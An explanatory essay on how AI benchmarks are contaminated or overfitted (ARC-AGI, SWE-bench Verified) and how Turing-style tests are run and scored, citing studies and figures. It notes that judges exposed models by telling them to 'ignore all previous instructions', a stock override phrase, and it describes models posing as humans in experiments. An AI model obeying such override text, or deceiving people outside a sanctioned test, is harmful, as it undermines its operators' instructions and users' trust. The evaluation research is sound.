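In the simplest case, the model has seen the exact question and its answer. Testers can check for this by giving the model the first half of a question and seeing whether it recites the rest word for word. They can also plant a marker string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file of a benchmark. Honest developers can then search for the code and remove those files before training. If a model can later recite the code, its training data contained at least one file that carried it. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, uses a marker string. But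 in 2023 OpenAI reported that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by accident, and left the benchmark out of its results. Marker strings can also miss copied questions, because somebody who copies a question into a forum post will probably leave out the code.

In the second case, the model has seen a near copy, such as the same problem with other names and numbers, or a translation. A search for exact matches will miss it, but testers can reword the questions and compare the scores. If a model solves a famous puzzle about a farmer and a chicken but fails when the chicken is changed to a goose, it was probably remembering the puzzle. The rewording must not make the question harder, though. A sum with larger numbers can be harder to work out, so a lower score on it might have nothing to do with memory.

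New questions deal with both of these cases, because a model can't have seen a question written after its training ended. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, the programmer Horace He tried it on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten that dated from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. A split that clean is very unlikely to be luck, even in such a small sample. The next model's training data may include the new questions, though, so testers have to keep writing more.

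A private test set lasts longer, and it also allows testers to estimate how much memory has helped. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the public questions and can solve a share *a* of any questions honestly. Its scores will then be

public score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

private score = *a*

If it gets 70% on the public set and 50% on the private one, *m* is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. This works only if the two sets are equally hard and large enough. With 120 questions in each, a model that scores around 50% could easily show a gap of 10 percentage points by chance.

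Poetiq, a start-up that builds puzzle-solving software around other companies' models, found that many of those models did significantly worse on the semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles than on the public ones, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq expected its own ARC-AGI-1 scores to drop for the same reason.

The third kind of memorising is dense practice on one kind of task. For example, a test might contain an unpublished sudoku, and the model might have trained on ten million others. The model hasn't seen this sudoku or a near copy of it, but solving it requires nothing new. Marker strings, rewording, fresh questions and private sets don't prevent this, because the test still uses a kind of puzzle the model has practised.

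### Gemini 3 and the colour code

Practice on look-alike tasks is probably best documented for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Chollet's team tried to give every task a different rule, so that remembering one solution wouldn't solve another task, and used unpublished tasks for official scores. These precautions work against memorising the exact tasks or near copies of them.

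Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, nevertheless concluded that newer models were overfitting both benchmarks, that is, learning the details of the training examples instead of something that carries over to new cases. Their evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as tables of whole numbers, with each number standing for a colour. The prompt didn't mention ARC or say that the numbers were colours, but while working on a task the model wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

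Those are the colours that ARC's files use. The model is unlikely to have guessed them, since two random picks from ten colours would both be right only once in 90 tries. It wasn't following the most familiar numbering either, since in the standard colour codes for computer terminals 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. It had almost certainly been trained on a lot of ARC material and recognised the benchmark from the layout of the numbers alone.

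This is strong evidence that the model was familiar with the benchmark, but much weaker evidence about how it got its answers. The colour code is in the public files, so a model could know it without any private task having leaked. A model that learned the code there may still be solving the problems. ARC Prize (2025) believed that the overfitting was helping models, but couldn't say how much or whether anyone had intended it.

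Deliberate practice would be easy to arrange. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple procedure:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the benchmark.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Use a program to check the solutions.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, then start again.

The loop can produce millions of puzzles because nobody has to write or mark them by hand. Eventually they cover the possible rules so densely that a private task will nearly always resemble one the model has practised. That leaves the model little or nothing to work out during the test, which was meant to measure its ability to do so.

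Developers can prepare for a test even when its tasks are private. The NVARC team, which won the 2025 ARC Prize contest, trained a small model on large numbers of generated puzzles and scored 24% on the fully private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, while the runner-up scored 17%. The contest allowed this. NVARC also used other techniques, including further training on each puzzle's own examples during the test, so the generated puzzles may not account for the whole lead.

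The remedy is to make the private tasks different in kind from the public ones. In ARC-AGI-3, the successor made of small video games, the private games share few mechanics with the public ones. The drawback is that developers and outside researchers can no longer learn much about the real test from the samples. The gap between public and private scores also no longer measures memorisation, because the private games are harder as well as different.

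### A lookup table that scores 100%

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, and a player has to discover the rules and goal of each one without instructions. ARC Prize itself has published a lookup table for these games, a script that scores 100% on all of them by replaying moves that people had recorded.

The script works because a game responds to the same moves in the same way each time. Block's machine needs a stored reply to every remark a judge might make, but a public game always starts the same way, so one winning list of moves is enough. The script doesn't have to explore, infer a goal or look at the screen. If a game started from a random position each time, a fixed list of moves would usually fail, although a larger table might still handle a small number of starting positions.

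ARC Prize released the script to demonstrate that public scores do not measure progress toward AGI, and it never puts those scores on its official leaderboard. Few developers would submit a bare recording, but a developer who has watched people play the public games can put the same knowledge into a system less visibly, for instance as training examples or advice in the prompt.

### Task-specific and domain-specific overfitting

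*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways in which a system can owe its score to preparation for the test:

- **Task-specific overfitting**: somebody built or trained the system with knowledge of particular games, and then tested it on those games. The replay script is an extreme case.
- **Domain-specific overfitting**: somebody prepared the system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on generated look-alikes or by giving it strategies that suit such games. It may do well on private games that it has never seen, but be no better at anything else.

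Task-specific overfitting covers exact test items and near copies of them. Domain-specific overfitting covers dense practice on similar tasks, as well as cases where the developer did the preparation and the system did no practice.

CompressARC, an entry to the 2025 contest by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, illustrates how much developers' knowledge of a test can contribute to a score. It has no training data. For each puzzle, it starts from random numbers and adjusts them to fit that puzzle's few examples. It still solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, so contamination can't explain its score. But its developers knew what ARC puzzles look like and designed the network to suit them, so it would be useless for an unrelated task such as processing a tax form.

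In 2019 Chollet had named the missing requirement "developer-aware generalization", which means coping with situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Most tests of machine learning require only that the situations be new to the system. A hand-written chess program meets that weaker requirement in almost every game, because it soon reaches positions that are new to it and handles them well. But much of the intelligence belongs to the people who built it, as with Block's machine, because a programmer who understood chess wrote down what to look for.

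Developer-aware generalization is a better target for a test of AGI, but it is awkward to test. Once somebody publishes a benchmark of a new kind of task, developers can prepare for it. The clearest measurement therefore comes from models finished before the benchmark came out. After that, a higher score could reflect a more general model, better preparation or both.

It is also unclear how different a situation must be to count as one the developer hasn't met. Every developer knows video games, and most know puzzles with hidden rules. If any resemblance disqualified a system, nothing could pass, including people, who have had years of schooling and plenty of practice at games. A sensible reading allows broad preparation, such as learning to read a grid or plan ahead, and excludes preparation aimed at the test. Many cases will fall in between. For example, a company that trains a model on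 thousands of varied puzzle games to make it explore better may have improved the model generally and also covered much of the benchmark.

ARC Prize accepts only general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3 on its official leaderboard. It gives every model the same short prompt, telling it only that it is playing a game and should try to win. This prevents anyone from adding advice at test time, but ARC Prize can't rule out preparation during training because it doesn't see the training data. It promises only to discount gains from such preparation "to the extent possible".

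### SWE-bench Verified

Tests made from real work become less useful over time, just as ARC's artificial puzzles do. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI could do the work of a software engineer. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. It has 500 human-checked tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a real bug report or feature request and has to change the code to address it. Hidden automated tests then check whether the change works.

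The projects and the original programmers' fixes are public, so any model trained on public code is likely to have been trained on the answers.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its report, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To check whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed. It found that the automated tests rejected working solutions in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks.

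Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that in 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular function names that were not in the instructions. In another 18.8%, they checked for features unrelated to the request. The audit also found models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproducing the original fixes exactly.

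Faulty tests and memorised answers make each other worse. The audit found faulty tests in 82 of the 138 tasks it covered, so at least 82 of the full 500 were faulty. An engineer who solved every problem correctly, but without inside knowledge or lucky guesses at function names, would score at most about 84%. The best model had already scored 80.9%. A model that had memorised the original fixes could score 100%, because it would use the required function names without being told them.

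A model therefore tends to fail the faulty tasks unless it has memorised the answers, so a pass is evidence of memory more than of skill. As the best scores approached the ceiling, more of any further improvement had to come from these tasks. *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (Moen, 2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that gains increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks scores, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

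Models that scored around 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored only about 23% on the public part of its replacement, SWE-bench Pro, according to Whale Alert. The new benchmark uses different and more varied projects, so these two numbers don't show how much of the drop is due to memorisation. SWE-bench Pro also relies partly on code with restrictive licences, which may discourage companies from training on it but can't prevent them. OpenAI said it would put more effort into tests that experts write privately. Such tests are less likely to end up in training data, but they cost more and outsiders can't inspect them for faulty grading. Even in SWE-bench Verified, where public tasks made errors easier to find, the errors remained for a year and a half.

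### People practise for exams too

Students practise on past papers for months, and most of us think their results are fair. It may therefore seem unreasonable to hold practice against a model.

Whether practice is a problem depends on what the result is supposed to show. A driving test is meant to show that somebody can drive, so learners should practise exactly what it contains. Likewise, a company that wants a model to fix Python bugs should train it on Python bugs, and can then claim that the model is good at fixing them. Practice becomes a problem when the company presents the score as evidence that the model can cope with things it hasn't practised.

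Psychologists avoid giving someone the same intelligence test twice in quick succession, because familiarity raises scores even if the person is no cleverer. ARC Prize's human volunteers saw each ARC-AGI-3 game for the first time when they played it, so a model that has trained on a million similar games hasn't taken the test under the same conditions.

The amount of practice also affects what a score shows. A student might do twenty past papers, which can't cover every question that could be on the exam. To do well, the student has to learn something from those papers that also works on different questions. A model that has trained on a million papers may not need to. If both score 90%, the student has given much better evidence of being able to learn, and by Chollet's definition is more intelligent. Testers could allow for this if developers published how many similar examples a model had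 trained on. Developers rarely publish this number, and they may not know it for a model trained on much of the internet.

The objection is right that contamination makes a pass weaker evidence of ability without showing that the system lacks the ability. The models that recited fixes from SWE-bench Verified may have been able to write them without having seen them. Similarly, a student who has seen the exam paper may still know the subject well, but the examiner has to set a different paper to find out.

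## Tests in which a judge may ask for anything

A judge who makes up the questions during the test sets a different exam every time. Developers can't store the answers because nobody has thought of the questions yet. Covering everything the judge might type would take something like Block's impossibly large lookup table. Building a separate narrow solution for each topic is also much harder when developers have to guess the topics. The best-known test of this type is Alan Turing's imitation game, now usually called the Turing test.

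### Turing's imitation game

In Turing's 1950 paper, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden contestants, a man who pretends to be a woman and a woman who tries to help the interrogator identify her. A machine then takes the man's place and pretends to be human, while a person tries to help the interrogator. Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) uses that comparison as the pass mark, so the machine has to fool interrogators as often as the man did. Most testers since Turing have asked only whether judges do better than guessing.

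Turing chose conversation because it can cover almost any subject. In the paper's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The organisers of a 2014 event used this forecast as a pass mark and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to forgive its mistakes.

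### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner founded a yearly chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the first one, held at a Boston museum, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, so they made it easier. Each contestant chose a topic, and the judges had to keep to it and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited the ten judges from the general public through a newspaper advertisement and gave them about seven minutes with each contestant.

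Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges thought it was human. It relied on old tricks, such as repeating a judge's words with the pronouns swapped, and the results were often nonsense. But Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as the topic, so the judges expected nonsense. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how a judge could have identified the program. Weintraub made two suggestions, one of which was to type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Both would have broken the rule against trickery.

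Three judges mistook a human contestant, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. Her topic was Shakespeare, and at least one judge thought no human would know so much about it.

Shieber compares the contest to a yearly prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Someone wearing springs on their shoes would win the first year, and everyone would then build bigger springs, because a year is too short to invent the wing. The organisers later dropped the limits on topics, but the conversations never lasted longer than 25 minutes. No program won the silver medal, which required fooling half the judges.

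### GPT-4.5 with and without a persona

Language models have since done far better. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, a judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine side by side, and then decided which was the person. A judge who guessed would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

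When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. When they left out the persona and told it only that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, judges picked it 36% of the time. Removing the persona lowered the rate for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B from 56% to 38%.

The 73% is good evidence that a language model with the right instructions can pass for a person in a short chat with an ordinary member of the public. Jones and Bergen argue that the persona doesn't undermine this, since every program needs instructions of some sort and a company could train the same behaviour into the model. That's a fair defence of the score as a measure of imitation, but it evidently doesn't measure general ability. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, yet it can't have made the model any better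 at mathematics or planning. Judges also picked GPT-4o, without a persona, as the human 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, although GPT-4o was far more capable.

The judges could ask anything, but they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, both of which the first Loebner contest would have banned as trickery.

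### Longer and stricter trials

In five minutes, a judge can send each contestant only about four messages. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment with a fixed fifteen minutes, which allowed about eleven. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona, and judges picked it as the human 59% of the time. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison because its model and persona were the same in both experiments. Its score among people from Prolific fell from 65% to 56%, a difference small enough to be chance. Even with the extra ten minutes, judges could not reliably identify either model.

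Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which makes up much less of the training data than English. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same instructions as the human players and had it write its own persona. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and judgements based on language were wrong more often than right.

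The games lasted a long time, but the players were also answering someone else's questions, and a typical judge asked only five. The sample was also so small that judges who can really pick out the human two-thirds of the time could still produce a result like this by bad luck.

Machines have failed other trials. Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit. They also excluded students of computer science and philosophy, because Turing had said that the interrogator shouldn't be an expert on machines. Only one of 37 interrogators mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model than those that had passed, so the unlimited time may not be the only reason it failed.

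Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, avoided that problem by giving the same model an easy test and a harder one. In the easy test, people chatted with it for two minutes and said whether they thought it was human. The harder test lasted five minutes and put a person and the model side by side. A quiz screened out inattentive players, and the judge and the human contestant each earned a 50-cent bonus if the judge was right. The model passed the easy test and failed the harder one. Rahimov and colleagues criticise Jones and Bergen for offering no such bonus and for having the same people act as both judges and contestants. Bonuses may matter, but Rahimov and colleagues changed several rules at once, so their experiment can't show which change made the model fail.

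Testing by text also hides many of the cues that distinguish a machine from a person. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation in English. Listeners judged real speakers to be human 87% of the time, but the best machine only 38%.

### Two-hour tests

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice, and *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) sets out another strict version of the test, in which everybody involved must try to expose the machine.

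| Rule | Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee | Any number, all experts on AI and how it fails |
| Human competitors | Three, unknown to the judges | Any number, with the same expertise |
| Length | Two hours for each judge with each candidate, 24 hours in all | At least two hours in a row |
| Medium | Text | Any that allows language |
| Pass mark | At least two judges think the machine is human, and its median rank for humanness equals or beats that of at least two of the people | At least half the judges rate the machine as more human than at least a fifth of the people |

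A longer test is harder to game because the judge can ask more questions. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, a judge could send about 88 messages in two hours. A system with narrow solutions for 90% of possible topics has a 66% chance of getting through four messages on different topics, but only about a one in ten thousand chance of getting through 88. Judges who make small talk lose this advantage, which is a good reason to insist on experts.

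The pass marks differ more than they seem to. In the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, a machine so convincing that the judges could only rank the candidates at random would still fail the ranking rule 44% of the time, because it has to match or outrank two of the three people. The bet calls for at least three trials per session but doesn't specify how many the machine must win.

Under the Metaculus rules, the same machine would almost always pass. With five human competitors, it passes if at least half the judges guess that one of the people is the machine, even if the other half all identify it correctly. So although the interview is very demanding, the machine only needs to be more convincing than the least convincing people.

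Nobody seems to have run either test. The Daily Dot explained in 2014 that Eugene Goostman hadn't settled the bet, partly because its conversations lasted only five minutes. In October 2025 the Metaculus question was still open, with an estimated date of May 2029. Forecasters on another Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

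### Giving the system a job

A judge could test whether a system can do a job by giving it the job. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Thousands of narrow programs could together earn full credit on that measure, but Nilsson wanted researchers to build a system that could be taught jobs, as people are. The coffee test applies the same idea to a household chore, in which a system must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen rather than answer a judge's questions.

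Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for online courses on AI, proposed the Turing-AGI Test in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* in January 2026. A system passes if it can use a computer with internet access to do remote work as well as a skilled person. The judge can choose any such work, and designs several days of it without revealing it in advance. For example, the judge might train the system as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback as it works. Ng argues that the Loebner contests rewarded programs for imitating typing errors, which no employer wants.

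A good judge would also include problems that the instructions don't mention. Hawkins suggests an office job with a manual in which a few rules conflict. The system has to notice the conflict and either ask for more information or refer the case to a manager.

The main weakness of Ng's test is that Ng doesn't specify how many jobs the system must do. A system with many narrow solutions could easily pass a test of one job. Passing would be much harder for such a system if ten judges independently chose different jobs, but the test would then require weeks of work from the system and from the professionals it was compared with.

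### Models that judge each other

A language model can also be the judge. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, define a Generalized Turing Test for any two systems, A and B. B questions an unknown partner, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a copy of A with instructions to imitate B. B then guesses which it is. If p(A, B) is the chance that B guesses correctly, A passes when

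p(A, B) ≤ 1/2 + ε

Here ε is a small advantage over random guessing that the testers are willing to ignore. With ε at 0.05, A passes if B is right no more than 55% of the time. When A passes, Mitropolsky and colleagues write A ≥ B. If B can't also pass against A, A ranks strictly above B.

The comparison might reflect ability because B can ask for anything that B itself can do, and A reveals itself if it can't do the same.

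To rank many systems this way, the comparison should be transitive, so that A ≥ B and B ≥ C together imply A ≥ C. This can fail because A ≥ B only shows that A can fool B, and C may ask for things that B doesn't. Suppose B and C can both write palindromes and A can't. If B never asks for one, A can pass against B. If C always asks for one, B can pass against C, but A will fail.

Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the inference holds under certain conditions. The main one is that B, when it is the judge, sometimes asks its partner to imitate C and then questions it as C would. If B does this with probability ζ, C's advantage over guessing when it judges A is at most

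α/ζ + β + γ + δ

In this formula, α and β are the advantages allowed in A ≥ B and B ≥ C. γ measures how far B's imitation of C as a judge differs from the real C, and δ allows for the chance that A imitates C worse directly than it does while imitating B. If α is 0.01 and B starts the nested game one time in ten, the first term is 0.1, which is tolerable. If B starts it one time in a hundred, the first term is 1 and the formula guarantees nothing, because no judge can beat guessing by more than 1/2.

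Mitropolsky and colleagues tried the test on nine language models in 2,160 games. With ε at zero, the comparison was just under 60% transitive, and that figure rose as they relaxed the threshold. Some of the failures of transitivity may be noise. With only 50 to 80 games per comparison, two indistinguishable models could easily fall on either side of the threshold by chance.

They also scored each model on how often it succeeded as imitator and judge combined. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 77%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 73%. The small model Ministral 8B came last with 45%. The ranking is broadly similar to those on conventional leaderboards, which is striking because the testers supplied no questions.

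A system can do well on one half of the score and badly on the other, though. GPT-5.4 fooled other models 91% of the time, but was right only 55% of the time as a judge. Since B both sets the standard and does the judging, a capable system that is bad at questioning is easy to match. More turns don't necessarily help such a judge. Gemini kept fooling Ministral no matter how many turns Ministral had, but when Claude Opus judged Gemini's imitation of Opus, three turns instead of one raised Opus's accuracy from 40% to 90%.

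Judges can also catch an imitator without testing its ability. For example, if every copy of B has the same secret password and B asks for it, A will fail however capable it is. Mitropolsky and colleagues propose letting A question a copy of B beforehand, so that it can learn the password. A must lose access to the copy before the test begins, or it could pass the judge's questions to the copy. In 88.5% of the games that Mitropolsky and colleagues analysed, the models asked about identity, style or similar signs. Only 7.2% of the games had questions about subjects such as science or logic and none about those signs.

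### The costs of a free judge

The same system can pass with some judges and fail with others. Without a persona, LLaMa was picked as the human 47% of the time by judges from Prolific, which is close to chance, but only 26% of the time by undergraduates. The undergraduates were chatting with fellow students, so they could ask about campus slang or places to eat lunch. A claimed pass therefore means little unless the testers report who the judges were, what they knew about AI and whether they had a reason to try hard.

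Nobody can repeat a session exactly either. Each question depends on the last answer, so a second judge will soon be having a different conversation. Testers can publish transcripts, as Jones and Bergen did, and repeat the whole procedure with new judges to see whether the average changes. Long sessions make this slow. Three trials under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules would take 72 hours of interviews. Developers can also learn from transcripts which questions exposed the machine and train the next model to handle them. New judges can invent other questions, but this will get harder as the easy ones stop working.

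The most serious problem for a test of general ability is that imitating a person is different from being able to do what people can do. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about AI forecasts, notes that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy, in which case a highly capable system would fail the test. A system that knows more than any person has to hide it to pass, since in Jones and Bergen's games one of the better clues that a witness was human was that they didn't know something. A system without general ability can pass at least as easily, because a persona can win over judges who never ask for anything difficult.

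Work tests such as Ng's largely avoid this problem because pretending would not help the system pass. The judge can still ask for anything, but must be able to tell good work from bad. Listening to the calls may be enough to judge a call-centre job, but very few people could judge research mathematics.

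## Tests built from unfamiliar games

A game can put a system in an unfamiliar situation without a judge to make up questions. The designer invents the rules once, and every player encounters the same rules for the first time, so testers can compare results directly.

Such games suit Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, from the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more practice. Skill-acquisition efficiency therefore measures the skill a system reaches relative to its priors (what it knew at the start) and its experience (its practice). Skill counts for more on tasks that differ more from the practice.

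Nobody can measure all the prior knowledge of a model trained on much of the internet. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tried to design games in which that knowledge would be of little use, so that it would only need to measure how much practice a system had.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March. Each of its games shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

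Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In a game called cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and then work out that the goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that people have from infancy. Players need to know that objects persist, collide, fall and bounce, that one thing can be inside or outside another, and that some objects pursue goals. *ARC-AGI-3* rules out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green meaning "go". People who have played a lot of video games still have an advantage, because they will expect levels to get harder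 and will try the keys straight away.

ARC Prize divides its 135 games into three sets. It published 25 as a demonstration and keeps two sets of 55 private. It uses one private set to test companies' models, which involves sending the games to the companies' servers, and reserves the other for its yearly contest. The designers made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, to guard against practice on games that resemble the public set.

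They also needed each game to differ from the others. In practice, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Testers can use this check to decide what counts as a single task family, but it is lenient. If each game takes a 100-line program and 80 of those lines are the same, one program for both games needs 120 lines. That is only 40% shorter than 200, so the games count as distinct. Programmers may also overlook a shorter program that would solve both.

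To rule out luck, ARC Prize ran random players for up to a million moves and required that they never beat any level after the first. It also estimated how often random play would win each level and capped that rate at 1 in 10,000, though first levels can exceed the cap. In a game called ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

Guessing works better when a program does it systematically. In a summer 2025 contest on a preview version, the winning program learned which actions changed the screen, then tried as many of them as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Such a program needs many moves, which is a good reason to score players on how many they make.

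### The human trials

ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. They earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but that doesn't necessarily mean a typical person can solve a typical game. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (about 42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried one called bp35 did. The private games are harder still.

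### Scoring

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the system's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The final score is the unweighted average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can take any amount of time to think between moves.

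Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. A system takes 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions on the first four levels and fails the fifth:

| Level | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 2.5 |

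The system's score is 2.5 ÷ 15, or about 17%, even though it finished four of the five levels. Without squaring, it would get 30%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks a system that needs twice as many actions as people shouldn't get half marks.

ARC Prize has revised the scoring once, in April 2026. The baseline had been the second-best person's result on each level, which on at least one level was partly due to a lucky early choice. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline is now the median result among people who finished the level, or the slower of the two middle results if an even number finished. The revision also raised the maximum score on a level from 1 to 1.15, so that a system's fast result on one level can make up for a slightly slow result on another. Together, the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

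The published rules differ slightly on the new limit. *ARC-AGI-3* applies it before squaring, which allows a level score of up to 1.32, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives 1.15 as the maximum. This makes little difference in practice because each game's score is also capped. For example, a system that finishes four levels out of five can't score more than 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, however fast it is.

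People who give up don't affect the baseline. For the last level of bp35, the baseline comes from the slower of the only two people who completed that level. A score of 100% therefore means playing about as efficiently as a typical successful player on every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

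A LessWrong user called momom2 made a rougher estimate of 40–80%. ARC Prize had announced the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans and less than 1% solved by AI, which momom2 called "basically p-hacking", meaning adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The comparison was lopsided, since the human figure counts games that at least two people could finish and the AI figure is an efficiency score. But models scored around half a percent at launch, so they would have been far behind the average tester too.

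### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best official scores rose very fast. Since September, ARC Prize has reported them for two harnesses. The standard one lets a model keep only its own notes from turn to turn, while the other preserves the model's private reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | – |
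| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

The later standard-harness scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the others come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* also lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on 24 July but does not name the harness.

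The scoring formula makes the early scores look especially low. In a six-level game, the first level carries only 1/21 of the weight, so a model that completed only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people do, would score about 5%. The best model at launch scored about 0.5%.

Squaring the efficiency ratio could also exaggerate the rise in scores. A model that finished every level with three times as many actions as people would score 11%, and would reach 100% if it became three times as efficient. But this probably explains little of the actual rise, because ARC Prize found that once a leading model worked out how to play a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people. The low scores came mainly from games that models never worked out.

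### Better learning or better preparation?

A different harness can't explain the whole rise. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores were a "fleeting artifact" that would vanish once models had better memory. Memory clearly mattered, since Astra did far better when the harness preserved its reasoning. But scores in the standard harness also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, so the models must have become much better at the games.

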